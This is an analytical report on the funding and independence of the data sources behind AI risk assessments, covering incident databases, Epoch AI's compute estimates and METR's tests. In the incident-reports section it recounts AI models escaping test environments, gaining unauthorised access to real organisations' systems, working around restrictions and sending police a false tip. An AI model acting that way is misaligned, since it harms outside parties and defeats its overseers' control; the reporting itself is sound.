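# Who Pays for the Data Behind AI Risk Assessments

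## First-hand data and the reports built on it

An AI risk assessment is a judgment about what harm artificial intelligence does or may do, how likely that harm is, and how soon it might come. Governments, universities and small research groups publish these assessments as annual reports, public dashboards and dated forecasts. The writers rarely gather the underlying numbers themselves. Instead, they rely on organisations that log accidents, test AI models, estimate how much computing power companies use, or ask experts what they expect. The same few organisations appear as sources in one publication after another.

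Someone has to pay for the data, which raises the question of what happens to a summary when its sources run short of money. It also raises the question of what happens when those sources depend on the companies they measure, either for income or for access to models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), acknowledges in its introduction that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data.

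### Where the line falls

A primary measurement is data that someone collects first-hand about AI systems, companies, harms or expert opinion. An aggregator is a report, index, dashboard or forecast that combines primary measurements made by others. For example, if a laboratory gives a model 500 questions and counts the right answers, the count is a primary measurement, and an annual report that charts fifty such counts is an aggregator. Most cases are this easy to classify, but some organisations both collect their own data and combine data from others.

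Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, is one of them. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

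expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope: how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together from the available scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

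That formula does not distinguish scores by who ran the test. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself, copies some results from independent leaderboards, and takes others from developers' own reports. It acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and relies on its own runs and the leaderboards to offset this, since those results appear whether or not the model does well. Scores can differ considerably by source. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Test conditions vary, so the gap does not prove exaggeration, but readers of the index see only the combined result.

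It makes sense to classify each number rather than the organisation that publishes it. Each test that Epoch runs is a primary measurement, while its index is an aggregator. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the firm runs every component benchmark itself before combining the scores. Its indexes therefore summarise its own measurements, and a sceptic has only one organisation to question.

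Incident databases are harder to classify. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, draws on two. At the AI Incident Database, human editors review submitted cases, many of them from journalists, against a set threshold of AI involvement. They logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect cases from news in several languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database logged in all of 2025.

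This report treats both databases as primary measurement rather than aggregation, even though reporters found the incidents first. A newspaper story is an account of one event. Before anyone can count it, an editor or a program has to decide whether it describes an AI incident, whether that incident is new, and which month it belongs in. The databases therefore measure only incidents that reached the press and passed this filter. The gap between 362 incidents a year and 435 a month has much to do with the filter.

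### Four kinds of first-hand data

**Incident reports** each describe a single case in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The large reports get them from two sources, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. For some risks, these databases provide most of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second International AI Safety Report that this is true of harm from AI-generated fake content, for which there are few population studies.

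**Independent tests of models.** An independent evaluation is a test or review of an AI system or company by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor directs. Results are usually reported as the percentage of tasks a model gets right. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do unaided, popularised a second measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human professional needs. METR tested models on about 170 software and research tasks. For the best models of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of about two and a half hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. METR estimates in *Why donate?* that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months over six years. The aggregators repeatedly cite a few outside testers, chiefly METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. Developers supply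 many more scores for their own models.

**Estimates of computing power.** Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Capacity is easier to grasp in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI is by a wide margin the main supplier of these estimates. It keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, another of over 500 large computing clusters, and a third of data centres, tracked through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the AI Index relies on Epoch's hand-picked list of notable models, though Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) warns that the list is not a census.

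**Surveys of experts** produce a probability, a date or a predicted quantity, usually the median answer of a group. In one pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Only a few organisations run these surveys, and the Safety Report relies on one of them, the Forecasting Research Institute. AI companies also survey their own staff, and public forecasts have started to use those answers.

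### Who uses which source, and who pays for the summary

The forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The estimate used METR's time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up software engineers ("coding uplift").

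| Aggregator | First-hand sources | Who pays for the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues | Epoch AI for computing power and company revenue; METR for time horizons; Forecasting Research Institute for expert forecasts; both incident databases | The UK government commissioned it; the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the secretariat |
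| AI Index 2026, by Stanford HAI | Epoch AI for notable models; both incident databases; GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki for other data | Gifts to Stanford HAI |
| AI Futures Project forecast, August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | METR's time horizons and its study of programmers' speed; Anthropic's staff surveys; company revenue; Epoch's index | The forecast names no funder |
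| Epoch Capabilities Index, a public dashboard by Epoch AI | Epoch's own tests; independent leaderboards; developers' reports | Epoch's donations and paid work; Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method |

Epoch AI appears in every row. The forecasters also use its data in their model. Eli Lifland told Epoch AI (2026) that the group used the Capabilities Index to set the model's recent rate of software progress. METR appears in two rows and influences the forecasts just as directly. In November it estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had all revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff would more likely than not arrive during 2027. The most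 bullish of them had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people, all in response to the same METR report.

The companies being measured also supply figures. Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 put the coding speed-up at about 4 times, while METR's study of programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and his co-authors suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimate. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on a speed-up of 2 times. That is a defensible guess between two flawed measurements, but having so few measurements leaves a lot of room for judgment.

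Scorecards that grade AI companies also rely on what the companies disclose about themselves. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. When a company withholds information, a scorecard can give it a low mark, but an analyst estimating the computing power behind a model has one less input. Training data and computing resources are two of the areas where companies disclose least.

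The aggregators get their money from very different sources. The UK government commissioned the Safety Report, according to the official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt from industry reviewers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writing group also included Anson Ho of Epoch AI, one of the data suppliers.

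Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the AI Index, depends on philanthropy, according to its *AI Index* page. The Index shows its supporting partners as logos and gives no amounts. An unofficial wiki page, *AI Index* (2026), lists the 2026 funders as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys. That list is second-hand and needs checking, but if it is right, two companies whose models appear in the Index help pay for it. The steering committee's membership is on record and includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google, alongside a majority of academics.

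### Forms of support, forms of dependence

An organization that supplies first-hand data can have several kinds of funding, often at the same time. A grant supports a purpose without buying a particular piece of work, and ordinary donations work in much the same way. Under a contract, a customer pays for a specified product. Google DeepMind, for example, commissioned a report from Epoch AI on where current trends would take AI by 2030. The AI Index has also been a customer of Epoch's, so an aggregator sometimes pays its own source.

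A subscription buys ongoing service. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients a retainer with answers within 24 hours, and Epoch AI's past and present clients include the EU AI Office and the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Public budgets, funded by taxes, pay for bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In-kind support is help other than money, mainly free use of a company's models. Testing a model thousands of times is expensive at list prices, so free use can be worth a lot without appearing as income.

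The reliability of the data depends on who funds it. Payment dependence is reliance on money from the party being measured, or from someone with a stake in the result. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from Epoch AI, and Epoch uses it to score OpenAI's models against those of competitors. Even if every score is accurate, the arrangement still has an effect, because a paying customer decides which abilities get a first-class test.

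Access dependence is reliance on the party being measured for models, data, staff time or permission to publish, whether or not money changes hands. METR accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it still depends on those companies for access. Its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could slip out of control, required the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outsider has no other way to see how a company uses its agents internally, and each company can decline to take part next time.

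## Incident reports: who records AI harms and who pays

On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story about Rebecca Green, whose urologist used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and writes up the notes. The scribe falsely recorded that Green took psychedelic mushrooms. Five weeks later, on 18 September, the story appeared on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page as report 7975, under the heading Incident 1695.

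### From news story to numbered incident

A case enters the AI Incident Database (AIID) when someone submits a link to it. Anyone can do this, but few people do. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by May 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to follow foreign news. A harm that none of them reads about is unlikely to enter the database.

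An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident. The definition covers alleged harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system, as well as near misses, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights count even if they hit nobody. Green's case is easy, but the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard. A discriminatory algorithm helped officials accuse families of fraud, and nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. The editors could have logged a separate incident for every family, but they logged the whole scandal as one.

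If the incident is new, the editor gives it a number. Otherwise, the editor adds the article to an existing entry. Finally, volunteers and researchers label the incident using taxonomies, which are sets of standard questions about the kind of harm or the technical cause. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had labels under its main harm taxonomy and 188 under its main failure taxonomy. Software now does more of this work. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates every AIID incident on 13 kinds of harm, although, according to the page, voluntary reporting biases the sample.

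The AIID has few people to read reports and decide on them. The credits in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's founder, list one person under "AIID Editing Team", Daniel Atherton. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives a count of 148 new incidents for May to July. By 19 September, the newest incident number on the database's home page was 79 higher than the last one in the roundup. Both periods average about 1.6 incidents a day, even though several notable cases involving AI agents reached the news at the end of July. The steady rate could be due to a steady supply of stories or to a fixed number of editing hours.

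The editor's choices also affect the apparent pattern of harm. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and worked back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some cases are also added years later. A Kansas police lieutenant's arrest in October 2022 became Incident 1690 in September 2026.

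### Software and compulsory reporting

At the OECD monitor, a news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or irrelevant. California uses a third method, for self-driving cars only. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that any company testing them on public roads there must report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year, or face penalties.

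| Collection | How a case gets in | Size | Main costs | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits it; a human editor decides | 1,460 incidents in May 2026 | Editing time, web hosting | Donors, partners and sponsors |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort news stories | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in May 2026 | Software; users' time spent cleaning the data | The OECD, which member governments fund; users |
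| California collision reports | Companies must file | Up to 22 collisions a month, 2019 to early 2025 | Filing and processing | Self-driving car companies and the state |

A separate budget for the OECD monitor is hard to find, so outsiders can't work out its cost per entry. Automation makes it cheap to record many incidents, but it leaves work for whoever uses the data. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so two articles about the same event, published a week apart, can become two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

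The hazard category is even broader. One entry, the OECD's *Philadelphia Police Monitor Social Media for Threats Against AI Data Centers* (2026), describes police watching online criticism of data centres in case it led to attacks. According to the AI-written summary, no attack had occurred. Policymakers may reasonably want to know about such cases, but anyone who adds hazards to incidents and calls the total "AI harms" is counting this case as a harm.

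### Capture rate

The capture rate is the share of real events that a database records, so

recorded events = real events × capture rate.

Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in one year and the database records 20% of them, or 200. The next year 1,500 happen and it records 12%, or 180. Harmful events have risen by 50%, but the recorded count has fallen by 10%, so a reader who saw only the chart would think AI had become safer. The count would have risen only if the database had recorded more than 13.3% of the second year's events.

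The rate can fall that far without anyone hiding anything. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the definition. The pass rates multiply, so if 76.5% of cases get through each filter, about 20% get through all six. If the pass rate at the fifth filter alone drops to 46%, perhaps because an editor leaves or submissions pile up, the total falls to 12%.

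The count can also overstate how fast harm is growing. In the AIID, the cases matching Mengesha and colleagues' question about chatbots and self-harm rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that the number of US conversations about self-harm in which a chatbot responded badly grew by a factor of only 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total number of these conversations grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from around 60% to a third. These estimates are rough. The researchers had no better data, so they applied percentages that OpenAI published about its own users and models to every other company's chatbot.

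Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are still more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. At a steady 20%, the example above would give 200 and then 300, which correctly shows the 50% increase. But the argument depends on the method of collection staying the same, and at the AIID it changes with the editor's time and interests.

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID with California's compulsory collision reports for self-driving cars. Between 2019 and early 2025, the AIID never recorded more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state's reports reached as many as 22. This gap matters little, since the AIID was never meant to record every minor collision. The weak correlation between the two series is more worrying. It was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and allowing for delays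 in news coverage raised it only to 0.199. The state's figures shifted sharply in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no corresponding shifts in the AIID's. Self-driving cars get a lot of press attention, so there is little reason to expect a better match for technologies that get less.

### Who pays for the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. In March 2022, its post *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* announced a fivefold increase in funding, a new nonprofit to run the database, and the database's first paid jobs. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation that year. The grant appears twice, but the second entry is probably a duplicate. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended another $100,000. An earlier version of the database's About page, *Why "AI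 Incidents"?*, names a staff member of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, as a board observer.

Some of the help came as labour. In February 2024, the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* announced a partnership with UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety. UL's Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the database's code, while the Responsible AI Collaborative kept charge of the data, according to the institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. This removed a large cost but did not pay anyone to read submissions.

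By January 2026 the managers needed more money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) cited over 5,000 incident reports and more than 400,000 active users in 2025. Traffic had outgrown the servers' free capacity. In November 2025 the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database, and hosting costs jumped in December. The appeal describes a tight budget but doesn't give a figure.

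McGregor also argued in the post that philanthropy is a poor fit for maintenance, but invited donors to prove this wrong. The claim is somewhat odd, because the records of both known grants list their purpose as maintaining the database, so foundations evidently will pay for upkeep at least once. Perhaps the difficulty is getting them to pay every year, since a database still needs an editor long after the idea is no longer new.

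McGregor preferred to seek funding from the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help other companies follow rules and avoid trouble. The post announced a one-year trial with a small group of sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells AI governance software. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to its data, and chances to promote their brands. The trial should end around January 2027. Neither side appears to have published the fees or any results. McGregor labelled the appeal "Part I", but no second part seems to have been published.

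### What a compliance firm gains from the count

Trustible's customers keep a list of the AI tools they use. Under the partnership, Trustible (2026) says, they receive an alert whenever the AIID logs an incident involving a tool or supplier on their list. More incidents mean more alerts, and a frightening incident is a good reason to buy the software. McGregor says in Trustible's announcement that the service answers "why spend money on AI governance?"

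This payment dependence is unusual because a compliance vendor has reason to want more incidents, and more alarming ones, while an AI developer would generally want fewer under its name. Checking the AIID's independence by looking for money from AI companies will therefore miss the more likely bias. The database has also had ties to those companies. Its earlier About page lists an executive director who was also a product manager at Google.

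Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents the database logs and how editors evaluate them. This is consistent with "direct input" if the input concerns software features and data fields. But I would not expect sponsor input and editorial decisions to stay separate when editors have so little time. If a sponsor asked for better coverage of hiring software, for example, and an editor spent a month on it, the number of recorded incidents involving hiring software would rise, as it did for Kosovo, without the sponsor making any editorial decisions.

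There is no sign that this has happened, but there is some evidence of how readily the public takes up an alarming claim from the database. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, recount that an AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues treat the episode as a warning to make such declarations carefully. By June, McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) listed the *Guardian* story among the database's achievements.

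### What the companies disclose about themselves

Reporters and courts still uncover many serious harms. Atherton's summer list includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and several deaths after conversations with chatbots. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began during AI companies' tests, where outsiders could see little, and the public learned of them largely from the companies.

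On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, on 9 September. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

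Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed them, and the company reported nothing else as serious. No outsider could have searched nearly as many transcripts, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result. But the company was searching its own logs with its own model and using its own definition of severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, reported one further incident after testing Claude Mythos 5.

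Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It covers less serious behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

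The public can identify one of these cases because the police spoke about it publicly. An Anthropic model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia's unsolved murders website. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), 81 days after the tip arrived.

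A database that relies on news could not record these incidents until the companies announced them. A chart by month of publication would show a cluster of incidents from July to October 2026, though at least one of the break-ins happened in January. Many smaller cases may never be described individually. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The AIID had recorded fewer than 1,700 incidents of all kinds in its whole history.

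Companies have a strong reason to keep such records private. McGregor points out that an opposing lawyer would ask for a written account of harm in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to legal risk. This may well make products safer, but it keeps the incidents out of the public record.

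### Who must report, and to whom

Mengesha and colleagues summarise two reporting duties in the EU AI Act. Companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. The reports can trigger investigations, but nobody has a mandate to combine them or make them public. The legal definition of "serious" also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

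California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require anyone to publish individual reports, although the office is due to release anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow and does not require publication either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

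A false tip to a police website seems far below SB 53's threshold, so the public would have had to rely on Anthropic or the police to mention it. But a company testing self-driving cars in California must report even a minor collision within ten days, and any researcher can use the report. The difference exists because California made collision reports a condition of testing on public roads and no government has attached a comparable condition to general-purpose AI. It has little to do with which event is worse.

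The United States has no federal equivalent either. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that several research groups, including Stanford HAI, wanted a national incident database. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the relevant terms and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over its thresholds and suggests that governments start with security incidents, because companies are already used to sharing information about them. Security incident reports would probably cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but not Rebecca Green's medical record.

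## Computing power: one main tracker and one main donor

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and that largely determines whether the company must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. The leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they used for training. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were over the threshold, and 22 more that it thought were under it but could not rule out. Epoch took the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one of the 33, Inflection-2.

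Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, appeals to lawmakers because a company can work it out before training starts, long before the model can be tested. It is also a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that models trained with more compute tend to perform better.

Forecasters care about how fast the compute behind leading models grows. OpenAI's influential early estimate was that it doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and put the doubling time closer to six months, which lowered the implied annual growth from more than elevenfold to about fourfold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth for frontier language models at five times a year.

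### Two ways to size a training run

The first method counts operations. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So

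training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 405 billion parameters that goes through 15.6 trillion tokens once:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active part counts.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

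Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that one Nvidia V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed 30% utilisation:

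2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI did not state the number format, which affects the peak speed, so Epoch assumed the one a large company would probably have used. The utilisation rate is also an assumption. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and the estimate would be two-thirds higher at 50% than at 30%. When Epoch studied what was driving the growth in compute, it had utilisation figures for just 22 models. It therefore prefers to count operations when a developer publishes enough information.

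### When developers publish nothing

Developers have not published enough data to apply either formula to many of the most important models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the companies with bigger models stopped reporting. American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years either, so Stanford HAI warns that nobody can fully substantiate comparisons with Chinese models. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

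Physical evidence can replace some of this. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. It put the training run at 90 to 165 days. Multiplied together, these ranges give 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days.

If there are no such clues, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

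That check may make the method look more accurate than it is, since it can only include models whose compute is known. If a company that doesn't disclose its compute has found a more efficient way to train, it would get high scores from less compute, and the method would overestimate how much it used. The estimates also can't be used to show that more compute produces better scores, because they are based on that assumption, and Epoch tells users to filter them out of any such analysis. The method also doesn't work for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computing while they answer. Eight of the 33 models over the EU threshold, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no estimate, only a judgment that they probably crossed it.

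Epoch labels each record by its uncertainty, and intends the true value to fall inside the range 90% of the time.

| Label | Range around the estimate | An estimate of 10^25 FLOP could really be |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower or higher | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times lower or higher | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times lower or higher | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

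The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more precise than its label indicates. Even so, the estimates are least certain for the most important companies. Epoch rated nine estimates on the list of 33 as high-precision, and none of them was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Full disclosure would not settle every argument. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, and used a smaller model to do it. Developers may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and there is no agreed rule on whether to count the large model's compute.

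In September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a model from 2025. At fivefold annual growth, later runs should have surpassed it several times. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than that, or outsiders can no longer measure them.

### What Epoch has to keep up to date

The database of AI models held 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. Prominent models are usually added within days, but obscure ones can take months. Staff decide which models are "notable", partly at their own discretion. The documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while Epoch AI's *AI Models* page sets it at 1,000, probably because one page is out of date. The definition matters because Stanford HAI relies on the Epoch staff's selections when it reports that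 the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30.

Data on chips has to be collected separately. Epoch AI published its database of chip sales in January 2026, using financial reports and analyst estimates because manufacturers often keep exact sales secret, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Other databases cover who owns the chips and who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. DeepMind's range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ranges involve "some guesswork". Of the five companies covered, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over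 time, which it gave as electrical power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

The data centre collection needs fresh satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a fourth collection, which covers AI companies' revenue, funding, staff, users and spending on compute. These figures all go out of date quickly. The number of models to track is also likely to grow, since Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

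The AI Index also takes its hardware charts from these collections, and Epoch AI lists further citations by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the *AI 2027* forecast. The KIRA Center, a German think tank, relied heavily on the database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's compute strategy, and says the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. Citations like these are much easier to find than a public decision that would have gone differently without the data. The closest link to regulation is the count of models over the EU threshold, which policymakers can use to estimate how many systems a rule would cover.

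### The funding list

Epoch AI's *Funders* page itemises donations of $70,000 or more. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

| Coefficient Giving grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
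| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

All other donors with a listed amount gave $2,211,000 between them. They are the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($646,000), Jaan Tallinn ($600,000), Likith Govindaiah ($400,000), Leopold Aschenbrenner ($200,000), Sentinel Bio ($165,000), Girish Sastry ($100,000) and Carl Shulman ($100,000). Coefficient Giving's share is therefore

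47,845,707 / (47,845,707 + 2,211,000) = 95.6%

The October grant makes up nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total, but the imbalance existed before it. The share was already 93% at the end of September.

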